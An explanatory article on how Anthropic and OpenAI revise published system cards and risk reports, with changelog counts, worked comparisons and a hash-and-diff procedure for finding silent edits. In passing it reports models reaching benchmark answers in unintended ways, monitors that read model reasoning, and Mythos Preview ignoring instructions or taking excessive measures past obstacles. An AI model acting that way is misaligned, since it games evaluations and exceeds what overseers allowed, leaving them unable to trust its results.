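# Silent revisions and post-publication corrections to AI system cards and reports

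## What system cards are and how they come to be changed

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it looked for and the safeguards it put in place. The cards have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages and covers subjects from biological weapons and hacking to the models' honesty and their scores on coding tests. Developers keep these reports on their own websites and can change them at any time. Some changes come with a dated explanation, but a reader can find the unexplained ones only by comparing an old copy with the new one.

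The terms "model card" and "system card" are used loosely, and for tracking changes they mean the same kind of document. Anthropic called its March 2024 report the *Claude 3 Model Card*. It now puts "system card" on the cover, but its developer documentation still lists the reports under the heading "Model cards".

A launch post is a separate web page that announces a model, usually with a table of scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on a test of hacking ability. Launch posts give little detail about how the tests were run. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it summarized in a few sentences how often the model misbehaved in testing and referred readers to the system card for the rest.

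A technical report is written like a research paper and focuses on how a developer built a model and how well the model performs. It may have a chapter on safety testing or omit the subject. People mix up these labels too. Fortune (2025) calls the document that OpenAI released with GPT-4.5 a "technical paper", while Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article about the release, calls it a "system card".

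Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models at once. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a risk report sets out the overall level of risk, while a system card covers one new model and how that model changes the most recent assessment.

### Who writes the reports and who relies on them

A developer's own staff write its system cards and run most of the tests described in them. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 4.8 tests in-house and credits outside groups for the rest. The Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that different research teams at OpenAI calculate different scores and pass them to a central team for publication.

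Buyers and investors use the scores to choose between models, and Forlini adds that topping a leaderboard can help a company hire engineers. Reviewers use the cards to judge a release. One reviewer, who wrote *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* on the web forum LessWrong, starts covering every new frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) by reading its card. Researchers cite the cards as evidence. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores AI companies on openness, lists the Claude 4 system card among its sources on how Anthropic collects data from the web.

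Governments also read system cards. According to a TechCrunch article copied under the title *Open AI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), OpenAI called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability ahead of a 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a scheme in which AI companies answer questions about how they manage risk. In its answers, which appear in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI briefly describes its testing of the GPT-4o model and links to the system card for the details, so part of an official record is a link to a page that the company controls.

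### A report about a model that is still changing

Developers save a large model's state at various points during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. Anthropic calls checkpoints "snapshots", a word that journalists also use for saved copies of web pages. A dated copy of a page or file, such as one saved in the Internet Archive, is better called an archived copy.

Testing starts well before training ends. OpenAI gave outside red teamers GPT-4o checkpoints from several stages of training, over several months before release. Anthropic evaluates several checkpoints of each model and bases its final judgment on both the release candidates and the trend during training. It also tests a "helpful only" version that lacks safeguards. Results in the Opus 4.8 card are for the final checkpoint with safeguards on, unless the card specifies otherwise.

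A team that wants to publish a card on launch day has to write it while the model and its evaluations may still be changing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that a score depends on the checkpoint, the time and computing power allowed, the harness (the software that lets a model use tools) and the grading. Chen said these are all typically still shifting in the last days before a launch. OpenAI puts the resulting noise at a few percentage points for most tests. A card can therefore be slightly out of date on the day it appears, even if nobody was careless or dishonest. Some developers include a general warning about this. In the card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) wrote that figures for the model in actual use "may vary slightly".

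The model keeps changing after launch. OpenAI published the GPT-5 card on August 7, 2025. On October 3 it replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version trained to respond better to people in distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares this version with the August 15 version and reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65 to 80%. From then on, the August card described an older model than the one ChatGPT used by default.

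A system card usually lists scores for earlier models beside those for the new one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both warn that these comparison scores may come from later versions of the earlier models. Two cards can therefore show different scores for what looks like the same model even though OpenAI has edited neither card. Readers looking for altered scores could mistake this difference for a revision, which is a change to one document after its first publication.

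### Why the web address is not enough

A developer can change what a web address shows by overwriting the file there or by forwarding visitors to a newer one. The landing address for Anthropic's Fable 5 card redirects to the published PDF, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* by the software company Bike4Mind. Two people who follow the same link two weeks apart may read different text. They can't tell from the cover date which version they have, because Anthropic left it at June 9, 2026 when it revised the card on June 11 and June 25. Librarians and legal scholars use the term "content drift" for a change in what an address shows after someone has cited it.

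In academic publishing, an organization other than the author usually keeps the record of changes. Authors can replace a paper on the preprint server arXiv, but the server numbers each version and keeps the earlier ones available, so a citation to version 2 still leads to version 2 after version 3 appears. A journal that corrects an article normally publishes a notice and links it to the article, under standards that many publishers share. The company that writes a system card also publishes and archives it. It may keep the old versions, but publishing on the web does not require it to.

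### What changed

Revisions vary greatly in importance. The table groups them by content and gives an example of each kind from the cards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra.

| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording or typing error | Anthropic changed "behaviour" to "behavior" throughout the Fable 5 card. |
| Figure | OpenAI replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. |
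| Description of the test | Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" for one Opus 4.8 test. |
| Model version tested | Anthropic changed the label "Mythos" to "Fable" on charts in three places. |
| Risk statement or commitment | Anthropic changed its summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low". |
| Description updated because the product changed | Anthropic rewrote its account of a safeguard after altering the safeguard. |

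A token is a word or part of a word, and a token limit caps how much text a model may process in a test. A reader who believed the limit applied would have thought that Opus 4.8 earned its score with far fewer resources than it had. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block some requests, so the name on a chart determines which product the scores describe. Alignment risk is, roughly, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic said it made that change to bring the summary into line with the body of the card.

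Unlike the other changes in the table, the rewritten safeguard did not involve a mistake. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard against use of the model to build competing frontier systems. Anthropic later changed it so that such requests went to a weaker Claude model. Each description was accurate for the version of the safeguard it covered, so the older text is still the right one to cite for how Fable 5 behaved on launch day, even though Anthropic has replaced it.

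The order of the table is only a rough guide to importance. A revision matters if it is a material change, meaning one that could alter a reader's conclusion about the model's abilities, its risk or the developer's commitments. Changing a score by a fifth of a percentage point is seldom material, but correcting a typing error can be, because a missing "not" could reverse a finding.

### How far the developer disclosed it

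Silent revisions are the least disclosed kind of change, because nothing in the document reveals them. The GPT-4.5 system card, published in February 2025, contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model." OpenAI deleted the sentence hours later, for reasons that Fortune called unclear. The change is known because people had already read the first version, and Interconnects pointed its readers to the original.

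A new date with no explanation is slightly better. Anthropic (2026) collects short summaries of its system cards on its Transparency Hub page, under a heading dated October 2, 2026. A returning reader can infer from the date that something has changed but has to work out what.

A footnote or short note at least tells readers what a change concerns. In a one-sentence note at the end of the introduction to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had updated the card on April 24, 2026, to add information about safeguards for its API, the service through which other firms build the model into their products. The note does not identify the added passages.

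A changelog is a dated list of revisions, in the document or beside it. The Astra card opens with one, which had six entries by September 29, 2026. In the HealthBench entry, OpenAI wrote that it had revised the scores to correct a misconfiguration in the earlier tests, but it gave neither the old scores nor the new ones. Readers have to find an archived copy to learn whether the error had inflated the model's scores.

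A developer discloses a change most fully when it records the change in a changelog and keeps the old version available. The June 11 version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is still online at its own address, with the word "low" in the summary, so readers can check the June 25 changelog entry against the text it corrects. The changelog does not link to the older version, which makes it harder to find than it should be.

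A correction notice states what was wrong, what replaced it, when and why. A changelog entry doesn't always do all of this. Anthropic's entry on the token limit includes the old and new wording and the date but no reason, while OpenAI's entry on HealthBench includes the date and the reason but no numbers.

Both minor and important changes can be disclosed or made silently. Nobody is worse off if a developer silently corrects its spelling, but a silent change to a risk statement can leave two careful readers arguing over different texts without knowing it. Even when an important change is disclosed, a hurried reader could miss it among minor edits. Anthropic's changelog, for example, lists the change to the risk level along with the switch to American spelling.

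### Why developers revise

Developers often have good reasons to revise a card. They find mistakes, as Anthropic did when it noticed that it had described a grading change for one test, BenchCAD, that did not yet apply to the scores it published. They also get new results after publication. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026 and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. Sometimes products change or related ones are released, and the Astra card gained further appendices for two sibling models and for Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Sometimes developers plan a revision from the start. In a card published before the GPT-5.6 models were available to everyone, OpenAI promised an updated version for when they were.

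Outsiders also find problems in system cards. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that the Astra card had "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal test for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), not even the number of questions. To address that criticism in the card itself, OpenAI would have to revise it.

Leaving an error in place is usually worse than changing the report, because errors can spread to other reports. Anthropic writes that it generally takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies' published results or from public leaderboards, so a wrong score in one developer's report can end up in a competitor's comparison table. The objection to silent revision is therefore that readers aren't told about the change. When OpenAI changed several benchmark figures in the Astra launch post within hours of publication,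 Chen was not surprised, but wanted companies to make it a norm to report what has changed about a test whenever they revise its score.

Developers can also add a new document instead of editing the old one. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several addenda to its cards, one with the date of the update in its title. Since 2025 the company has also run a web page of safety test results. It promised to update this page periodically, whereas it described system cards as sharing results "at launch", according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. An addendum leaves the first report intact for anyone who has cited it, but a reader who opens only the original card may never learn that the addendum exists.

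## How AI developers record changes to published reports

Anthropic and OpenAI both revise system cards after publishing them. Anthropic lists the revisions at the front of the card. OpenAI has used a changelog, one-sentence notes, labels on new sections and separate addenda, so readers may have to look in several places to find out whether one of its cards has changed.

### Anthropic's changelogs

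The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has a changelog on page 2. The first two entries, dated July 16, 2025, record an added footnote and fixes to small formatting errors. On September 2, Anthropic added a third entry about wrong numbers for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. The entry refers to a footnote and notes that Anthropic had already published the correct numbers on August 5, in an addendum about a newer model, Opus 4.1. For four weeks, Anthropic had two documents online with different results for the same test, and readers could have noticed only by reading both.

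Anthropic adds a changelog to a system card when it first revises the card. The launch-day copy of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, has the executive summary on page 2, where a changelog would otherwise be. If an Anthropic card has no changelog, either the company has listed no revisions or the reader has an old copy. The first revision can come on the day of release. Anthropic dated two entries in the Opus 4.5 changelog November 24, 2025, the day it released the model.

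Some entries are much more informative than others. In one of the fullest, in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered two scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Anthropic explains that an improved check for cheating had flagged more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. The entry gives the old and new scores and the number of flagged answers, describes how Anthropic re-marked them, and links to a blog post. Anthropic also notes that it rechecked only the best-scoring of its single-agent setups. Its other single-agent scores might therefore still include some cheating.

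The changelog for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, is much less detailed. In one entry, Anthropic wrote that it had corrected the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. The entry doesn't include the old findings or the new ones, so a reader without an older copy of the card can't tell whether the correction made the results look better or worse.

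The changelogs in six cards, from Opus 4 to Fable 5, have 35 entries. Fourteen show both the old and the new wording or value in full. Another six only add material, so they have no old text to show. The other 15 describe a change without showing exactly what it replaced. Five of the 35 entries record replaced test scores, and only three of those, all in the Opus 4.6 card, include both the old and new numbers.

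Changelogs can contain mistakes. In the Fable 5 changelog, Anthropic lists its correction about the BenchCAD test under Section 8.15.4, which covers teams of AI agents, but the contents page lists BenchCAD under Section 8.16.4.

Anthropic occasionally also marks a change in the body of a card. In the Opus 4.6 card, it promised a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage work. It later added a dated "Update" in parentheses after the promise, with a link to the finished report. This helps people who reach the passage through a search and never see page 2.

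### What happens to Anthropic's old files

At least some old versions of Anthropic's cards stay online at their own addresses, including the June 11 version of the Fable 5 card (Anthropic, 2026). Volunteers also keep copies, and one has posted the full text of that version as a web page, which is easier to search and compare than a long PDF.

In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison linked directly to the PDF of the Opus 4 card because Anthropic didn't seem to have a landing page for it. If a company publishes each version at its own address, a link like this keeps opening the old text, with no sign that a newer version exists. A landing page that forwards visitors to the latest file, like the one for Fable 5, solves this problem but causes content drift. Readers need both kinds of link, and a changelog would be a natural place to put them.

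Anthropic records changes to its system cards less carefully than changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities in its models. It numbers the policy's versions, and the Opus 4.8 card links to separate files for successive versions and prints the old and new definitions of one weapons threshold side by side. The system cards have dates but no version numbers, so people who cite one have to identify the version by its latest changelog entry.

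A changelog also covers only edits to one card, and a developer may record a changed view of a risk elsewhere. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report, and mentions the change in its online summaries of models it released later. Someone who checked only the changelog of an older card could miss this change.

### OpenAI's notes, addenda and Deployment Safety site

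OpenAI publishes its cards on a website called Deployment Safety, usually as a web page with a PDF version. In autumn 2026, the "Updates" list on the site's home page had eight items, including new system cards, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and an "October 29, 2026 Update" to the card for GPT-6 Luna. Only two of the eight titles included a month or a full date. The list is a good way to find new addenda, but the items all appear to be separate documents, so the list is little help in finding edits to existing cards.

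OpenAI doesn't necessarily change the publication date at the top of each card when it edits the text. The web version of the GPT-5.5 card still has the heading "Published April 23, 2026", although OpenAI added a note to the introduction about an April 24 update. OpenAI repeats the note on a landing page on its main website. The cover of the PDF version also has the April 23 date. A reader who looked only at the heading or the cover would think nothing had changed since launch.

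Publication dates aren't always reliable, either. The web version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) is dated May 5, but the cover of the PDF is dated May 4. The web version of the card for o3 and o4-mini has a more serious mistake. Its heading is "Published March 1, 2024", more than a year before OpenAI released the two models in April 2025. A timeline based on these headings would put the o3 card before the card for o1, an earlier model.

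The o3 card also contains one of OpenAI's clearest records of a revision. About a year after release, the company added a section on whether a monitor can detect bad behavior by reading the model's reasoning. The section opens with the date it was added, April 24, 2026, so readers know which part of the card is new. However, OpenAI inserted it as section 4, and the tests for dangerous capabilities now follow as section 5, so an older citation by section number may lead to the wrong place. The new section also includes the sentence "We assess GPT-5.2 Thinking using the evaluation suite", which seems to be left over from the card for a different model.

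The top of the same page has a banner with a warning that the system is no longer in production and a link to the current card. A PDF saved on someone's computer can't provide this kind of useful notice.

OpenAI often records a change to a test in the next model's card without changing the earlier card. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI explained that it had a new version of the HealthBench test and had recalculated older models' scores. It also said it had dropped two image tests and two of its tests of whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning. These notes help readers of the GPT-5.5 card, but readers of the GPT-5.4 card also need to know that a later document gives different scores for the same model, and why.

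OpenAI has also qualified results in footnotes, notably in the o1 card. With GPT-6 Astra, it adopted a changelog at the front of the card, similar to Anthropic's.

### The practices compared

| Developer | Changelog | Dates | Old values stated | Old versions kept | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, on page 2 after the first listed revision | Yes, for each group of entries | Sometimes | At least some, at separate addresses | Sometimes |
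| OpenAI | In the GPT-6 Astra card; notes or labels in the GPT-5.5 and o3 cards | Yes, for the changes it notes; some publication dates conflict or are wrong | Not for the HealthBench correction in the Astra card | The original stays up when OpenAI issues an addendum; an edited web page replaces the old text | Sometimes |
| Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

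The comparison doesn't cover the four developers marked "Not checked". They may keep better records than Anthropic and OpenAI, or no records at all. To fill in the row, a reader could open the newest copy of a card, look on the first pages and at the end of the introduction for a date later than the model's release, and check the developer's website for an addendum.

Anthropic's system is easier to use, mainly because it appears in the same place in every revised card. Neither company reliably provides a full correction notice with a link to the previous version.

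### Counting the entries in six Anthropic cards

Anthropic's changelogs have a regular form, so their entries can be counted. In the table below, each top-level bullet point under a date is one entry, whether it concerns a comma or several scores. Indented points count as part of the bullet above them. Counting them separately would raise the total from 35 to 42. Days are counted from the model's release to the date above the entry. The first three cards have only a month on the cover, so the table uses the day Anthropic released the model.

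| Card | Release | Entries | Days from release (entries on that day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | 3 | 55 (2), 103 (1) |
| Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 9 | 0 (2), 1 (1), 11 (6) |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 8 | 1 (3), 5 (3), 12 (1), 29 (1) |
| Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | 4 | 1 (4) |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 1 | 6 (1) |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | 10 | 2 (7), 16 (3) |

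Of the 35 entries, 17 date from the first two days after release and 32 from the first 30 days. The three later ones are all in the Opus 4 card. A copy saved on launch day is therefore quite likely to differ from the version most people read.

The next table sorts the same entries by what changed.

| What changed | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, formatting or a broken link | 11 | Removing a repeated "of" (Opus 4.5) |
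| Figure or other result | 7 | Replacing a chart that showed scores on the wrong set of questions (Opus 4.5) |
| Description of the test | 5 | Changing "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified" (Opus 4.6) |
| Model version tested | 3 | Removing a quotation that came from another model (Mythos Preview) |
| Risk statement or commitment | 3 | Adding that Anthropic still avoids training on the model's written reasoning (Opus 4.5) |
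| Description updated because the product changed | 1 | Rewriting the account of a safeguard (Fable 5) |
| Other added material | 5 | Adding a section on a web-browsing test, WebArena (Opus 4.5) |

Sorting the entries takes some judgment. Anthropic calls one correction in the Opus 4.5 card a typo, but it changed "Claude Opus 4's ability" to "Claude Opus 4.5's ability". The table lists it as a change of model version because the old sentence was about a different model. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports fixing "two model name typos" without giving the names. That entry is in the first row, but it would belong with the model versions if the mistaken names were those of other models. When an entry covers two kinds of change, the table lists it under the first one mentioned.

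A little over half of the entries (19) changed something about the results, tests, model, risks or product, rather than just fixing wording or adding other material. These changes weren't necessarily significant. For example, no score in the Opus 4.6 changelog moved by as much as a quarter of a percentage point.

### What the count leaves out

The count includes only the changes that Anthropic chose to list, so it would leave out any silent edits to these cards. The changelogs also don't cover launch posts, where Anthropic repeats many of the same results.

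Some of the counted copies are early, so they lack any entries that Anthropic added later. The copy of the Mythos Preview card dates from two days after release, the Opus 4.8 copy from June 19, 2026, and the Fable 5 copy from July 22. Using early copies weakens the finding that most revisions come early, since a copy made two days after release can't contain a revision from the third month. The six cards are also only a selection, as Anthropic has released several newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026 and Haiku 5.5 in October.

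The number of entries also doesn't measure how careful Anthropic was with a card, partly because longer cards have more room for errors. Willison put the length of the Opus 4 card at 120 pages, and Bike4Mind lists the Fable 5 card at 319. The Fable 5 card has more than three times as many entries, but only slightly more per hundred pages (about 3.1 versus 2.5). The count also depends on how staff group fixes into entries. On December 5, 2025, Anthropic used six bullets for a set of mostly tiny fixes to the Opus 4.5 card, whereas a single bullet in the Fable 5 changelog covers all the "minor formatting corrections".

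### Why open record-keepers can look worse

These problems become much more serious when someone compares two developers. The length of a changelog depends on how many errors a card contains, how many of them the developer finds and how many of its corrections it discloses. So although Anthropic had listed 35 changes in six cards and OpenAI had noted one update to its GPT-5.5 card, these counts don't show that OpenAI makes fewer mistakes.

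Suppose one company publishes a card with 20 errors, corrects ten and lists all ten in its changelog. A second company publishes a card with 40 errors, corrects ten and lists only one. The second card still has 30 errors and the first has ten, but the second company's changelog is a tenth as long.

OpenAI's cards contain errors with no visible correction. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compares how often two models flatter users. The text gives 0.145 as the new model's score and 0.052 as the older model's, but the table below it reverses them. The table must be right, because lower scores are better and OpenAI reports an improvement. In the GPT-5.5 card, the average length of the model's answers on one medical test is 3,818 characters in the table and 3,893 in the text. The table is probably correct here too. OpenAI explains how it lowers scores for long answers, and only the table's figure produces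 the adjusted score it published.

These are small errors, and Anthropic's cards have them too. The contents page of the Opus 4 card still has two sections numbered 7.4.3, even after Anthropic corrected formatting errors in the card. A short list of corrections, or none at all, is poor evidence that a card is accurate. A count of listed changes would also not include OpenAI's silent deletion of a sentence from the GPT-4.5 card, which mattered more than most of the entries in Anthropic's changelogs.

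Automated monitoring can distort the comparison in the other direction. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, reported that OpenAI had updated its GPT-5.5 system card on August 27, 2026, but OpenAI had only changed a list of links to recent articles on the card's landing page. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* has a similar alert for August 19. The service rated these changes as low in severity and put the last substantive update at April 24, but anyone who only counted its alerts would think that OpenAI kept rewriting the card.

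Reviewers of system cards can give developers credit for openness if they look for it. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's Fable 5 card with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes Anthropic for putting worsening safety results beneath a reassuring headline, but those results came from the card itself. The reviewers also credit Anthropic with revealing more than its competitors about test questions that had leaked into training data. Their published summary doesn't mention changelogs, so it gives developers no credit for keeping good ones.

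If customers and journalists treat a long changelog as a sign of carelessness, a developer can improve its reputation by listing fewer changes. But a long changelog isn't proof of good work, since the company may have published in a hurry and left readers to find the mistakes. The Opus 4.6 card has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Readers can admire Anthropic for listing eight corrections to that card and still wish it had made more of them before publication.

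A fairer way to judge record-keeping would be to compare saved copies of each developer's cards and calculate what share of all the changes the developer disclosed. Anthropic would score higher for disclosing its spelling corrections, and OpenAI would score lower for not disclosing its deletion from the GPT-4.5 card.

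## Comparing saved copies to find changes

To find changes that a developer left out of its changelog, a reader has to compare copies of the report from different dates. The software for this is free, and the steps are the same for system cards, launch posts and risk reports.

### The procedure

1. Save the report itself as well as the page that links to it. Put the date and time in the file name and write down the web address. Make any highlights on a duplicate, because adding them changes the file.
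2. Compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The most common kind, SHA-256, is a string of 64 letters and digits. The command is `shasum -a 256 card.pdf` on a Mac and `certutil -hashfile card.pdf SHA256` on Windows.
3. Collect older copies from as many places as possible and compute their hashes too. Copies with the same hash are the same file, so there is no need to compare them.
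4. Extract the text of the copies that differ and run it through a comparison program (a "diff" tool), which marks the words that someone has added or deleted.
5. Bracket the date of each change. The new wording went online after someone saved the last copy with the old wording and before someone saved the first copy with the new wording.
6. Check every difference against the changelog, and every changelog entry against the differences. A difference without an entry may be a silent revision. An entry without a difference may be about a chart, or the developer may have made the change before anyone saved the older copy.

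Comparing hashes is a quick way to rule out a change to a PDF, but a poor way to detect a meaningful change, because files with the same wording can have different hashes. If someone exports the same document to PDF twice, the hashes usually differ because the software records the time of export in each file. Web pages are even less stable, since many sites insert new links or code at every visit.

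A hash can also help to show that nobody has altered a saved copy since a certain date, if someone else recorded the hash at the time. Maltego's *Content, Photo and Attachment Hashing*, a help page for a tool that saves web pages, warns that a hash doesn't prove the content was unchanged before the capture. A dishonest person could edit a page, save the edited version and compute a valid hash. An independent copy is much stronger evidence, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the Internet Archive to save the page on the same day.

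Dates also need care. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), the tracking service captured an old version of that card on July 8, 2026 and a new one on July 14. It lists July 14, the day it detected the change, as the "effective date". Anthropic dates the edit July 10 in the card's own changelog. A service that checks every day should have noticed by July 11, so either ConductAtlas missed some checks or Anthropic put the new file online later than the changelog date. It is unclear which, so the safe conclusion is that the file changed between July 8 and July 14. Time zones can also shift a date by a day. ConductAtlas made its first capture at 00:08 Coordinated Universal Time, when it was still July 7 in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

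### Where to find older copies

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is usually the first place to look. A reader enters a web address and gets a calendar of saved copies. For a launch post that changed within hours, like the one for GPT-6 Astra, these copies may be the only public record of the first figures. However, the archive saves pages at irregular times and may have nothing from the days that matter. A landing page and the PDF behind it have different addresses, so both are worth looking up. An archived page can also combine text and images saved on different days, so a chart may be older or newer than the paragraph beside it.

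Old files on a developer's own server are better evidence, because they are complete and there is little doubt about who published them. One example is the April 7 version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the danger that its Claude Mythos Preview model might act against the company's intentions. Anthropic revised the report three days later, but the old file is still online at its own address. Such files can be hard to find, because some file names on Anthropic's server are long strings of letters and digits, and nobody could guess an old address from a new one. Old blog posts and articles can help if they link directly to a PDF, as Simon Willison's did for Anthropic's Opus 4 card. A developer can delete an old file at any time, so anyone who finds one should save it immediately.

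Volunteers' text conversions make it easy to check a particular claim. For example, one conversion of the June 11 version of the Fable 5 card shows that Anthropic (2026) already rated alignment risk "very low" in Section 2.1.2.1. That fits the company's explanation that it later changed the summary to match the body. But a conversion can garble tables or lose footnotes, so a reader should confirm any important wording in a PDF.

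Some volunteer versions aren't copies. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card Wiki* is a set of 55 linked pages that a language model generated from the 244-page card. Its wording would differ from Anthropic's throughout, so comparing the two wouldn't help identify revisions. The wiki includes 162 figures with their original numbers and page references, so it could help someone check a chart.

Companies that build products on the models sometimes keep copies too. Bike4Mind's *Model Cards* is a small archive intended to last even if access to the models changes. Readers of any secondhand copy have to look for a changelog at the front to tell which version it is.

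### Automated trackers

Trackers save people from having to check a page every day. ConductAtlas' *How the archive is captured and verified* describes daily checks of 789 documents from 343 organizations. The service computes a SHA-256 hash of each document. If the hash has changed, it compares the text sentence by sentence and stores the new version with the time, the web address and, where possible, a reference to a Wayback Machine copy.

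ConductAtlas mostly tracks terms of service, privacy policies and similar documents, and it designed its severity ratings for them. The ratings depend on things like which rights users give up and whether they can opt out. A "low" rating means a change hardly affects customers' rights. A developer could rewrite its conclusion about a dangerous capability without affecting those rights, so a low rating doesn't mean readers of system cards can ignore a change.

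ConductAtlas uses Anthropic's Claude models to help produce the ratings, even when the document is Anthropic's own. It acknowledges that this kind of analysis makes errors, especially on documents with an unusual structure, and keeps a public log of corrections to its own records.

### False alarms

ConductAtlas counted 251 modified sentences in the July change to the Sonnet 5 card, plus one added and one removed. It attributed most of this to spacing, punctuation and page layout, and found no apparent change to the safety findings. The main change was a new changelog with an entry about BrowseComp, the web-search test, and how to reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

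ConductAtlas (2026) reports 251 sentence-level modifications on its comparison page for the two versions, but readers can't check that count on the website. A notice on the same page says that both versions are PDFs and "cannot be text-compared". The published hashes are more useful, because someone who finds an old PDF of the card elsewhere can compute its hash, see whether it is the same file that ConductAtlas saved, and then do the comparison independently.

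PDFs produce many false alarms because they store text by its position on the page. If a developer inserts a changelog near the front, later page breaks can move, and a footnote that used to fall between two paragraphs may now interrupt a sentence. When Anthropic added page numbers to the *Alignment Risk Update*, 60 stray numbers appeared in the extracted text. A reader can reduce false alarms by removing page numbers, rejoining broken lines, reducing repeated spaces to one and comparing word by word instead of line by line. But removing all numbers and punctuation would hide important changes, such as a moved decimal point.

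Saved copies of a system card's web page can differ even when the card itself has not changed. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change to the page for OpenAI's GPT-5 system card between September 5 and September 7, 2026. It reported that OpenAI had removed a reference to an article about a security incident and replaced it with links to three other articles. The reference was in a "Keep reading" list at the bottom of a short landing page, and the change did not involve the system card itself. Without that context, the summary could sound as if OpenAI were hiding something.

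ConductAtlas does provide the before-and-after text for this page, and both versions list three articles. Two articles published on September 6 replaced the two oldest, from August 26 and September 1, and the remaining article moved from the top of the list to the bottom. As with the August alerts about the GPT-5.5 card, the site was probably just displaying recent articles. The summary was also slightly wrong, since only two of the three links were new. Readers of such alerts should check both texts before repeating the summary.

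### A worked example: the Mythos Preview risk update

The two versions of the *Alignment Risk Update* are a good test of the method because both are available as complete PDFs. The report is about whether Mythos Preview might take actions on its own that later contribute to serious harm. In both versions, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The main problem Anthropic had seen was that the model sometimes ignored instructions or took excessive measures to get past an obstacle and finish a task, but it had found no evidence that the model had hidden goals.

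The revised version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has a changelog dated April 10 with four entries, but its cover still shows the original date. The table below lists the differences between the two versions.

| Where | April 7 | April 10 | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1: risks covered | Risks in general | "at least the alignment failure modes we have identified in Mythos Preview" | Yes |
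| Section 1: expected result | A path to keeping risks low | A path to "significant improvement" | No |
| Section 10.2: risks covered | "alignment risks" | Problems similar to those found in Mythos Preview | Yes |
| Section 10.2: how far ahead | No stated limit | "at current and near-future capability levels" | No |
| Section 5.3.2: limits of the tests | One test named | "our evaluations" | Yes |
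| Section 5.2.2.1: monitoring | Broader description | Narrower description | Yes |
| Page numbers | Only on the contents pages | On every page after the cover | Yes |
| Footnotes | 22 | 21, with one wrong reference | No |

The most important change is in Section 1, the introduction. On April 7, Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work on reducing risks "in order to keep risks low", and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". A reader could reasonably have taken this to cover every kind of alignment risk, including the danger that a future model would secretly pursue its own goals. On April 10, Anthropic limited the statement to the kinds of misbehavior it had already found in Mythos Preview, and no longer expressed any confidence about problems it hadn't yet seen.

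Anthropic disclosed this narrowing in the changelog, but not the change in the expected result. A significant improvement might still leave a risk high, especially if models become more capable in the meantime. The old sentence is slightly ambiguous, because "doing so" could refer to speeding up the work instead of keeping risks low. The two versions are closer on that reading, but only the first links Anthropic's achievable path to the goal of keeping risks low.

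In the first version of Section 10.2, which is about future models, Anthropic saw no "fundamental barriers" to making progress quickly enough, though it warned that success was "far from guaranteed". In the second, it kept the warning but limited the claim about barriers to "current and near-future capability levels". The changelog entry covers only the change in which risks the forecast includes, so someone who relied on it would not know that Anthropic had stopped short of a forecast for much more capable models.

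The next sentence in Section 10.2 also became more cautious. Anthropic originally wrote that it expected to need significant resources to keep alignment risks low, but the revised version says it expects to need them "even for just" problems like those in Mythos Preview, which suggests that other problems could take more. The changelog entry covers this reasonably well.

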